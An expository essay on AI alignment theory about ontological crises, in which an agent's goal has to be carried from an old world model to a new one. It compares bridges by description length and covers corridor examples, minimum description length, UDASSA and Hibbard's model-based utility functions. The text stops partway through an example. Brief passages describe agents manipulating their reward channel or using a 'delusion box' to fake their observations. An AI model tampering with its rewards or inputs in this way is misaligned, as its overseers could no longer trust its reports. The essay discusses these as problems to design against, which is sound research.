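# Choosing the simplest bridge between world models: description length, description languages and intended meaning

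## What is a bridge between world models, and why do several fit equally well?

A world model is the set of states, laws and observations by which an agent represents its environment. Computer scientists often call it the agent's ontology. The agent uses the model to predict where its actions will lead, and it needs some measure of which outcomes are better. If a designer writes that measure in the terms of one model and the agent later adopts another, the measure no longer applies to anything the agent represents. Someone, or some procedure, then has to supply a bridge, which is a map of which parts of the new model correspond to which parts of the old one. Several bridges can agree equally well with everything the agent has observed and still give the measure different meanings. One proposal is to choose the bridge with the shortest description. It borrows from a theory of prediction that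 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express.

### Goals written in the terms of a model

Designers often express a goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the agent's model, with higher numbers for better states. If the model is a corridor of four cells, the utility function might assign 1 to the rightmost cell and 0 to the other three. The agent then picks the actions that lead to the highest expected number.

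A rule of this kind has values only for the states on its list. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, illustrates this with a program that analyses gene sequences. Its goal has to use the same categories as its knowledge of genes, such as base pairs. If the program learns of some more fundamental part of a gene, the goal has to be reworded so that it keeps the same effect in the world. Pärnpuu credits the first definition of the problem to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc describes an agent that uses classical mechanics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model ties to the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces that one, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all, so the utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc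 calls this an ontological crisis.

The problem can arise even when the goal is precise. The worked example in *Ontology identification* is an agent whose task is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The agent's representation of carbon atoms may still change.

A designer could avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its model, but the agent would then be weak. Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to generalise across multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance requires a more accurate model. The designer could instead define the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation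 of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that the designer cares about, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the channel than to make those changes.

Inputs need their own bridge. *Ontology identification* also describes an agent that simulates whole universes and uses a fixed function to turn simulated photons that strike its webcam into predicted webcam data. That function connects a model to observations, whereas de Blanc's problem is to connect one model to another.

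### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with models small enough for a person to write out in full. Each has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) share the same actions and readings, since these belong to the agent's body.

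The bridge φ maps new states to old ones because the utility function is defined on the old states. A new state gets the value of the old state it corresponds to. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new state's value is then the average of the two old values, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. The argument for expecting a near match is that both models describe the same reality and so ought to resemble each other.

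To turn this into a number, de Blanc adds a reverse map from old states to new ones, written ψ here, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree too. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is the true probability of an outcome and q the approximate one. With logarithms to base 2, an approximation that gives probability 1/2 to something certain has a divergence of one bit. One that gives it probability 0 has an infinite divergence. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

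Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where each D adds up the divergences of the matrix columns. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose. The printed formula has an extra factor in each, and the dimensions of the matrices do not allow it.)

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it highly premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about the choice of model remained open. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry seems minor, since the score makes the comparison in both directions and always treats a model's own matrices as the true ones. The same reader likened minimising differences to Occam's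 razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The likeness is loose, because every term in the score measures a disagreement between predictions and none measures how simple φ is.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on a corridor. In the agent's old model, the corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

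A hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score, found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped the new end cells to the old end cells, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It split the middle cell, with 0.503 going to old cell 2 and 0.496 to old cell 3. The corridor is symmetrical, so the slight difference probably reflects only where the search stopped.

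De Blanc notes that a trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting point. This description fits the trip from the old model to the new and back, where the two interior cells return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85. It fits less well in the other direction, where the new middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

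The translated goal gives 1 to the new right-hand cell and 0 to every other cell, which matches intuition. The result is this clear only because the goal concerns an end cell. The reading "right end" occurs in exactly one state of each model, so any map that respects the sensor must match those two states. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the translated utility would have been 1 in new cell 2 and 0.503 in the middle cell, and neither model settles whether the designer would have counted the middle cell as a success, a failure or half of each. Even for the end cell, de Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent should perhaps stop one step short of the wall, since the corridor is longer than expected.

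### A thousand cells become 1,001

The problem is easier to see in a longer corridor. Suppose the old model has 1,000 cells and the new one has 1,001, with the same actions and sensor. A definite map sends each new cell to a single old cell. If it also keeps the cells in order, covers every old cell and respects both ends, it must merge exactly one pair of neighbouring interior cells. The new corridor has 999 interior cells, which form 998 neighbouring pairs, so there are 998 such maps.

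Each of the 998 maps mispredicts exactly two moves. For example, one map merges new cells 300 and 301 into old cell 300. A step right from new cell 300 leads to new cell 301, which still counts as old cell 300, but the old model predicts old cell 301. A step left from new cell 301 goes wrong in the same way. The other 2,000 combinations of cell and move are predicted correctly, as is every sensor reading. A map that merges cells 617 and 618 makes the same two errors there. De Blanc's score would be infinite for all these maps, because they give probability 0 to moves that do happen. If every prediction is allowed the same small margin of error, and the reverse map divides the merged cell evenly between its two halves, all 998 maps get the same finite score.

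Now let the goal be to stand in old cell 500. Where the agent ends up depends on which pair the map merges.

| Merged pair of new cells | Number of maps | New cells that count as old cell 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair from 2–3 up to 499–500 | 498 | 501 |
| 500–501 | 1 | 500 and 501 |
| Any pair from 501–502 up to 999–1000 | 499 | 500 |

More exploration would not help, because the agent already knows that the corridor has 1,001 cells and how every move works. The 998 maps are rival readings of the goal, not rival hypotheses about the corridor, and a fact about the designer could decide between them. If the designer picked cell 500 by counting from the left wall, the right answer is new cell 500. If the designer counted from the right wall, old cell 500 was the 501st cell, and the 501st cell from the right in the new corridor is cell 501. The intended bridge is the one that translates the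 goal so that it still means what the designer meant. A deviant bridge fits the evidence equally well but changes that meaning.

A stochastic map can blend the candidates instead of choosing one, and this is roughly what happened in de Blanc's test. A corridor of five cells has just two maps of this kind, and the φ that the program found is almost exactly their average. An equal blend of the 998 maps would give new cell 500 a value of 500/998 and new cell 501 a value of 499/998. The agent would go to cell 500 because its value is higher by 1/998, and that difference doesn't depend on where the designer was counting from.

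Several bridges can also fit perfectly. In a ring of ten cells that all look alike, each of the ten rotations maps the ring onto itself without error, so we can't choose among them by fit alone either.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

If several bridges fit equally well, we have to choose between them by some other property. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which algorithmic information theory defines exactly.

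Kolmogorov complexity is defined using a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. Given the index number of any other machine and an input, a universal machine reconstructs the other machine from its number and computes what that machine would have computed (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff Induction*, 2026). General-purpose programming languages such as LISP and Java are universal in the same sense. On a fixed universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

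Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program can print it with a loop that needs only a fixed instruction and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write. By contrast, nearly all records of 10,000 fair coin tosses have no program much shorter than one that lists the tosses, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Another universal machine would give somewhat different lengths, but the difference is at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No general procedure computes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, so in practice people find a short program, whose length is an upper bound on K(x).

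The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose y is a record of 10,000 coin tosses and x is the same record with heads and tails swapped. Each has a complexity of about 10,000 bits on its own, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to swap the symbols. Conditional complexity is the natural measure for a bridge because the agent already has both models and needs only the map between them.

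A simplicity prior turns program lengths into probabilities. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has n bits, the prior gives that hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The weights come from imagining that coin tosses supply the machine's input, in which case a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the version in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

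In ordinary prediction, a poor prior does limited harm. Sterkenburg proves that if a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives one of them a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, its total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than n bits, however long the data run. (The loss on each observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it.) The proof requires only that every hypothesis has some weight, and Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything to it. By contrast, the prior alone decides between bridges that fit equally well, because evidence multiplies all their weights by the same factor. Odds of 1,024 to 1 at the start are still 1,024 to 1 after a million observations.

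The proposal is to use description length to choose among the bridges that fit best. The agent either takes the one with the smallest K(bridge | old model, new model) or keeps them all and weights each by its length. If the agent must also choose the models themselves, the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize each bit of the bridge relative to each bit of the physics, and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that we might get those penalties wrong. In the long corridor both models are given, so only the length of the bridge matters, and "merge the interior pair next to the left wall" takes fewer bits to state than "merge cells 617 and 618".

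## How is the length of a bridge measured?

The length of a bridge depends on what its program receives as input and on whether the bridge's mistakes count towards the total. Let φ be the bridge that maps new states to old ones, M₀ the old model, M₁ the new model and D a record of what the agent has observed. As before, K is the length of the shortest program, and L is the length in whatever code the designer has picked. There are four obvious ways to measure the bridge's length.

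| Formula | What it charges for | What comes free |
|---|---|---|
| K(φ) | The whole map, including any facts about the two models that the map relies on | Wrong predictions |
| K(φ given M₀ and M₁) | Only the correspondence between the models | Both models, and wrong predictions |
| L(φ) + L(D given M₀ and φ) | The map, plus the corrections that its predictions need | The old model |
| L(world) + L(bridge) | The laws and starting state of a world, plus the map from that world to the agent's observations | Nothing, if the pair reproduces the observations exactly |

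For a corridor, the first two measures hardly differ. K(φ) includes about 10 bits for the number of cells, which a program given both models can read from its input. The difference would matter more if the old model were a list of chemical elements and the new one a theory of quantum fields. A bridge that picks out carbon atoms has to use the masses and charges of particles, and K(φ) would include the bits needed to specify those numbers, although the agent already has them.

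### The corridor in bits

A lookup table is the most laborious way to write a bridge, since it lists an old cell for every new cell. In the long corridor, each entry is one of 1,000 old cells and takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. The whole table takes 1,001 × log₂ 1,000, or about 9,976 bits. Nearly all such tables, like nearly all records of coin tosses, are scrambles with no shorter description.

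A bridge that merges one pair of neighbours needs only a rule. To merge new cells k and k+1, the rule keeps the number of every cell up to k and subtracts 1 from the rest. In Python this is "i if i<=k else i-1", which has 18 characters and takes 144 bits at 8 bits per character. A more compact language would need fewer. There are 998 possible values of k, so specifying k takes just under 10 bits. The total is about 154 bits, and the simplicity prior gives the rule roughly 2 to the power of 9,822 times the weight of a typical table.

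Some values of k can be encoded in fewer than 10 bits. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) describes a code in which a whole number n takes l(n) + 2l(l(n)) + 1 bits, where l(n) is log₂(n + 1) rounded down. Zero then takes 1 bit and 498 takes 15. Suppose the program uses one bit for which wall to count from and this code for the number of pairs to skip. Merging the pair next to either wall then takes 2 bits. Merging a pair in the middle takes 16, so the plain 10-bit index is shorter for those pairs.

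Preferring shorter descriptions therefore rules out the scrambled tables and ranks the two end merges above the other 996, but it leaves those two tied. If the goal is to stand in old cell 500, the left-hand merge sends the agent to new cell 501 and the right-hand merge sends it to new cell 500. A language that numbers cells from the left might make one rule a few bits shorter, but the choice would then depend on how the cells are numbered.

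### Charging for wrong predictions

None of these lengths accounts for errors. The usual way to trade length against errors is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it with points on a graph. A straight line is quick to describe but misses many of the points, while a polynomial that passes through all of them needs many coefficients. The principle is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D given H), where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the number that describe the data with its help. The second part of this two-part code has to describe only the errors, and its length is −log₂ P if H gives the data a probability P.

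For a bridge, H is φ and D is a record of the agent's moves through the corridor. The old model and φ together predict where each move leads. The new model can't be used here without counting its length, because a program with both models could work out every misprediction and the corrections would take no bits. If the agent makes every possible move equally often, each of the 998 merging bridges is wrong about one move in 1,001. Marking the mispredicted moves takes about 0.0114 bits per move, or 11,400 bits for a million moves. Every merging bridge needs the same number of bits for corrections, so the tie between the ends remains.

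Real agents don't spread their moves so evenly. Suppose this one spends nearly all its time in the left half of the corridor. A merge next to the left wall then causes many errors, but a merge next to the right wall causes hardly any, so the total is shorter for the right-hand merge. This breaks the tie, but only because of where the agent happened to walk, which has nothing to do with what the designer meant by cell 500.

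Corrections also let in bridges that contradict the sensor. One is "min(i,n)", where n is the number of old cells. It is 8 characters, or 64 bits, long and treats the last two new cells as the old right-hand end. It gets the sensor reading in new cell 1,000 and the step left from new cell 1,001 wrong. An interior merge also gets two things wrong, so if the code lists each exception once, "min(i,n)" gives the shorter total by at least 80 bits. If the code lists every occurrence, "min(i,n)" gives the longer total in the long run, because the agent meets the wrong reading on each visit to cell 1,000 and there are three errors for every two under an interior merge. This matters even for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end, which looked safe before, because under "min(i,n)" an agent one step short of the wall counts as being there.

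Grünwald points out that L(H), the length of the first part of the code, can be very large under one code and quite short under another for the same hypothesis, so the procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary. Stochastic bridges are especially prone to this problem. A stochastic map from 1,001 cells to 1,000 has 999,999 free probabilities. A table giving each to three figures, as de Blanc printed them, takes about 10 bits per probability, or some 10 million bits in total. At one figure, it takes a third of that. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for neural networks, where the parameters have to be rounded and the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. A program can avoid the table if the probabilities follow a rule, such as "average all 998 merging maps", which doesn't even need an index.

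### One bridge or a weighted average

Under the simplicity prior, the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code is also the most probable given the data, as Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*. Choosing the shortest bridge therefore means using only the most probable candidate, whereas a weighted average uses every candidate. In *Normalized Information Distance*, Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008) call weights of this kind a compromise between Occam's razor, which would keep only the simplest explanation, and a principle of Epicurus, which would keep them all.

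Averaging over the hypotheses is safer for prediction than choosing the single best one. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that both methods converge to the true probabilities if the true distribution is among the hypotheses. The bound on the total error grows in proportion to n, the length of the true hypothesis, when averaging, but exponentially with n when using the single best hypothesis, and they show that no better bound holds in general. This advantage disappears when the bridges being compared predict equally well.

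Averaging changes the translated goal. With the code that takes 2 bits for an end merge and 16 for a middle one, the two end merges have 28% of the weight each and the other 996 merges share the remaining 44%. The value of new cell 500 is the total weight of the bridges that send it to old cell 500, which is just over one half. The value of new cell 501 is exactly one half. The gap is about 1 in 58,000, compared with 1 in 998 when all bridges have equal weight.

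An agent that commits to a single bridge has to break the tie somehow (Poland and Hutter advise to "just pick any"), and its values afterwards don't show that there was a tie. The average keeps the tie visible, so a designer could instruct the agent to ask whenever two candidate cells have almost the same value. Without that instruction, the agent will walk to cell 500 because its value is 1/58,000 higher.

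### The distance between two models

Another approach measures the distance between the models themselves. Bennett and colleagues define the information distance between two strings x and y as the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and y into x. They prove that, up to a logarithmic term, this equals max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}, the length of the longer of the two shortest one-way programs. The measure ignores computing time.

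One direction alone would be a poor measure, because a very short program can turn any long random string into the empty string, though the two are hardly similar. Adding the two directions together would count whatever they share twice. For example, if two independent random strings have n bits each, a program can turn either into the other using a third string that marks the positions where they differ. The distance is therefore about n bits, whereas the sum would be 2n. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of an image and its negative, which are very close because "invert every pixel" works in both directions. A blank canvas and the *Mona Lisa* are far apart, because a program that starts from the canvas has to contain the whole painting.

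This is awkward for bridges because a new model usually has more detail than the old one. The maximum counts the information needed to restore that detail when going from old to new, even if the bridge is a simple rule for discarding it. The distance is also defined for a pair of models, not for a particular map between them. The two corridors are only a few bits apart, since each can be described from the other as "one cell fewer" or "one cell more", and this distance is the same whichever pair of cells the agent merges.

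There is a worse problem in the direction that a bridge needs, from the new model to the old one. K(M₀|M₁) is never more than K(M₀) plus a constant, because a program can ignore its input and print the old model from scratch. For example, a corridor of 1,000 cells has a short description, so a short program can print it whatever the input is. That program reproduces the old model perfectly, but the agent can't learn from it which new cell corresponds to old cell 500.

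The remedy is to make the map act on single states, as de Blanc's φ does, but this isn't quite enough. The rule "Send every new cell to old cell 1" acts on states and is shorter than any merging rule, yet it is wrong about every step to the right and about 1,000 of the 1,001 sensor readings. Counting the length of the corrections it needs would penalize it, but the designer then has to be careful about what counts as a correction. If a correction can be any program, the 20 characters "min(max(i+d,1),1001)", with d equal to 1 or −1, give the result of every move in the new corridor. That correction is itself the new model, which makes the bridge unnecessary. The designer can prevent this by adding to the length for each error separately, or according to the errors' probability under the bridge.

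In practice researchers approximate K with ordinary compression software. If C(x) is the size of x after compression and xy is the two files joined together, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Hurwitz and colleagues illustrate this distance with the strings "ababa" and "babab", which compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes when joined. Their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. The string "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes and to 8 when joined to "ababa", which gives a distance of (8 − 4)/5, or 0.80.

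The result depends heavily on the compressor. The program gzip usually searches only a 32-kilobyte window, so it misses similarities between parts of a file that are further apart. Large language models compress text well, but Hurwitz and colleagues report that they give unpredictable results when this distance is used for classification, probably because two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in the training data. Gzip also finds only repeated strings, so it would treat a photograph and its negative as unrelated. For bridges, the main limitation is that the method returns only a number, which could suggest that two model files have a lot in common but would not provide the map between them.

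### Simple worlds and simple bridges

The formulas so far take the old model as given, and most also take the new one as given. An agent still working out what its world is like must choose a world and a bridge together. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) treats a theory as a pair of programs. Program q generates the entire history of a universe, and program s, the bridge here, extracts one observer's data from that history. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). If a theory gets some of the data wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table b of the wrong bits to this sum.

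Without s, the shortest theory would be absurd. A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Its output eventually contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But s would have to specify where in the output the record is, which takes about as many bits as the record itself.

Astronomy provides a less extreme case. A model with the Earth at the centre describes the sky more or less as we see it, so its s is short. With the Sun at the centre, q is shorter, but s has to convert the planets' positions into positions as seen from the Earth. Hutter's rule, if both models predicted perfectly, would be to prefer the Sun-centred one exactly when it saves more bits in q than it adds in s. (The Earth-centred model also gets more bits wrong, which makes its b longer.)

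The same trade-off appears in a small example from *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger 2014) about an agent called Cai. Cai models its world as a grid of nine tiles, each white, grey or black, with itself as the black tile in the centre. At each moment it receives four colours, one for each neighbouring tile, in the order south, west, north, east. The first four moments are as follows.

| Moment | South | West | North | East |
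|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyan | Yellow | Yellow | Magenta |
| 2 | Cyan | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 3 | Cyan | Yellow | Cyan | Magenta |
| 4 | Cyan | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

Two hypotheses fit the observations. Under hypothesis A, the bridge is uniform, so black tiles always appear cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. But the physics is complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile. Under hypothesis B, the swap is the only law of physics, but the bridge is more complicated because a grey tile to the north appears cyan instead of magenta.

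The northern colour at moment 3 means different things under the two hypotheses. It was yellow a moment earlier, so under both hypotheses the tile was white then. Under A the tile has since turned black, but under B it must be grey, because no tile ever turns black. Bensinger gives Cai the goal of having as many grey tiles as possible, so how well Cai is already doing differs between the two hypotheses.

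A and B also predict different colours later on, so further observations could show which is right, which was not possible with the bridges in the corridor. Until then, the choice depends on length. A's physics has one more rule and two more exceptions than B's, while B's bridge has one more exception than A's, so B is probably shorter overall. This assumes that a bit of bridge counts the same as a bit of physics. If the designer weighted bridge bits several times more heavily, A could have the lower total.

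Giving bridge bits far too little or too much weight leads to absurd worlds. If they count for too little, the agent may conclude that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If they count for too much, it may conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own sensations, so that the whole bridge is "if something exists, I experience it". Hutter's sum, which weights bridge bits and physics bits equally, gives neither theory an advantage, because the record of experience is just as long in the apricot theory's bridge as in the other theory's physics.

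Any fixed positive weight on bridge bits eventually rules out the apricot theory. Its bridge has to grow with every new experience, while a theory that captures the real regularities needs extra bits only for what is truly random, and the apricot theory needs those bits too. The exact weight matters in closer comparisons, such as the one between A and B.

### Solomonoff induction and the fixed bridge

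Bensinger's larger argument is that Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction built on the simplicity prior, has the wrong kind of bridge. In the standard setup, the agent and its environment are two separate machines that exchange symbols on tapes. The bridge is an axiom that the agent perceives a 0 when the environment prints a 0, and a 1 when it prints a 1. Bensinger calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body could exist without each other. The agent can learn a lot about what its environment will print, but it has no hypothesis in which the environment rewrites its memory or melts its processor, as a volcano might do to a robot in Bensinger's example.

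In Bensinger's programme, naturalized induction, an agent has hypotheses that treat its own hardware as part of the physical world, along with bridges from the hardware's states to what the agent perceives and computes. The bridges would need a sensible prior and enough variety to cover damage and upgrades. Bensinger adds that such an agent could want things to be true of the physical universe, and not only of its sensory inputs.

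One defence of Solomonoff induction is that it already has flexible bridges. A program can simulate a complete physical world and then run a routine that reads off what the agent's camera would record. That routine is a bridge, and its bits count towards the program's length, so the prior favours a short total, much as Hutter's rule does. This seems right, but it does not help with the agent's own destruction, because the routine has nothing to read after an anvil has landed on the camera. A program needs extra instructions to stop at that point, and the agent has never observed its inputs stopping, so shorter programs that carry on printing symbols keep more of the weight.

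A reader of Bensinger's essay objected that a standard agent can still treat destruction as a state of the world in which it permanently loses the ability to earn reward. The reader also noted that people start out as intuitive dualists but revise that view when they see what drugs and injuries do to the mind. Bensinger accepted the first point but was not confident that such indirect fixes would be enough, because an agent needs to know about all the physical conditions its computations depend on, not just when it will die.

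More recent work has made part of the dispute precise. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only environments that a program can approximate in a certain sense. AIXI itself cannot be approximated in that sense, so it does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist and study the most direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence produced by one set of laws.

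The repair can fail on a very easy problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when an environment only repeats the agent's last action back to it, the repaired agent never learns this reliably for some sequences of actions, although the ordinary AIXI prior does. They also show that if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent that chose its own would ever produce the sequences that prevent learning. The repaired agent still predicts only a string of actions and observations, so a designer whose goal concerned grey tiles would need a bridge to identify which part of a hypothesis is a tile.

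## How many bits does it take to point at an observer or a valued object?

A complete physical model gives the state of every particle and the laws by which the particles move. The model includes the agent, its camera and whatever its designer cares about, but the same laws apply to them as to any other arrangement of particles. The bridge therefore needs a pointer, which picks out one part of the model. The pointer takes bits in addition to those for the laws. Choosing one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits.

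### Three kinds of pointer

An address in space and time is the most direct pointer. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so the address of one cubic metre within it takes 268 bits. Locating a cubic metre within a smaller region takes fewer bits.

| Target | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One person alive today | 8 × 10⁹ | 33 |
| One square metre of the Earth's surface | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
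| One second since the Big Bang | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 59 |
| One cubic metre of the Earth | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 70 |
| One cubic metre of the observable universe | 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ | 268 |

An address specifies a place, not an object. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a person passes through a cubic metre fixed relative to the Sun in about 1/30,000 of a second. A program that extracts a day of someone's life needs a rule for following that person and distinguishing them from the air and the furniture.

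A pointer can instead combine a description with an index. "Living human being" has about eight billion matches, so a 33-bit index picks out one of them, which is 235 bits fewer than the address of a cubic metre. To save anything, the description must take less than those 235 bits, or about 29 characters at 8 bits each, and nobody could define a human being in terms of particles in so little space. This method therefore saves bits only if the model already contains a definition of human beings, perhaps because the agent needs one to predict what people do. The conditional complexity of the pointer given the model is then little more than 33 bits.

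A pointer can also use a causal relation to the agent, such as "whoever typed the last message I received". The agent already has to locate itself to predict its observations, so this relation adds only the bits that describe typing and messages. But the person it picks out may not be the one the designer meant. If the designer wants the agent to look after Alice, and Bob borrows her keyboard and sends a message, the pointer moves to Bob.

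### UDASSA

UDASSA converts the number of bits needed to locate an observer into a probability of being that observer rather than another. The name combines the universal distribution, a simplicity prior over everything a universal machine can print, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai originated the idea in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. The programmer Hal Finney and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it further. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides conscious experience into observer-moments, each too short for any perceptible change. The universal distribution gives each observer-moment a weight, and we should expect to find ourselves in one with a high weight.

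Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from two-part programs, in which one part generates a universe and the other selects the observer from it. Hutter's pair of programs is divided the same way, but UDASSA also compares observers in the same universe.

Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, takes a simple estimate of the selector's length from Dai. An observer-moment's weight is its universe's weight multiplied by the fraction of the universe's resources that the observer-moment takes up. This fraction corresponds to the selector's length because a pointer to one part in 2ᵏ takes k bits. Finney derives several predictions from the estimate, including that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for people to exist and should not contain vastly more aliens than humans.

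The estimate is a problem for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. If each split has two equal branches, a pointer to one branch needs 1,000 bits after 1,000 splits. Finney infers that an observer's weight in such a universe is essentially zero, so most of our weight would have to come from universes with a single history. But a program for a single random history has to list the random outcomes, so the same 1,000 bits move from the pointer to the description of the world. Finney recognizes this and concludes that the outcomes would have to come from a pseudorandom number generator with a short seed. That is a strong conclusion about physics to draw from program lengths, and Finney does not find any of the possible solutions very attractive.

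### The world and the claw

These calculations rest on two assumptions. The first is that the shortest program for an observer's data computes a world and then uses a "claw" to extract the data from it. The second is that the program describes the world and the claw separately, so their lengths add.

The assumption about extraction is plausible, because listing a lifetime of observations would take far more bits than simple laws and an address. The assumption about separate parts is weaker, because a program can use the same bits twice. If the laws of physics take 500 bits, a claw could read those same bits as an address, and pointing to whoever is there would add almost nothing to the program's length.

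Even if the lengths do add, some copies of a person count for more than others. Suppose a million identical people are in identical rooms numbered from 0, and a claw uses the room number, written in the code for whole numbers from the corridor example. Room 0 takes 1 bit, room 1 takes 4, room 10 takes 8 and room 999,999 takes 28. The person in room 10 therefore has about a million times the weight of the person in room 999,999.

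A bet shows how odd this is. Suppose there are only two copies, in rooms 0 and 1. Each should be 8 to 1 confident of being in room 0, so each should accept a bet that pays $10 in room 0 and costs $50 in room 1. If both accept, together they always lose $40. Two copies could instead each have a weight of 1/2. Unequal weights are easier to defend if the universe contains infinitely many copies of a person, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

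A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what the shortest claws are. Room numbers were only an illustration, and even whether copies count depends on the kind of claw. If the claw uses addresses, ten copies have ten addresses of the same length, so together they have ten times the weight of one copy. If it uses a description and an index, each of the ten copies gets about a tenth of the weight a single copy would have, so together they have no more weight than one. Finney holds that copies do count, which fits addresses. The answer may also depend on the choice of universal machine.

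It is also unclear why the prior should favour observers at all, since a single quark is much easier to specify in the language of physics. When an agent is locating itself, its evidence rules out the quark, because a claw that extracts a quark's history outputs data that doesn't match the agent's observations. Observations can't test a pointer to a valued object in this way. The agent's camera could record everything Alice does, and the recording still wouldn't show whether the agent's goal refers to her.

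### Pointing at what the agent should value

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes writing the goal before the agent has a model and connecting it to the model afterwards. The designer can specify the valued thing with a text description, images or recordings. The agent learns a model of its environment, and an algorithm searches that model for the part that matches the specification. Hibbard wants to stop agents from tampering with their own observations, which an agent might do if it valued those observations.

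The environment in the worked example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, of which the agent sees only s and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of r and v was true, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent can also switch on a "delusion box", which replaces what it sees with values the agent chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when one of its actions equals r, the variable it does not see, and 0 otherwise.

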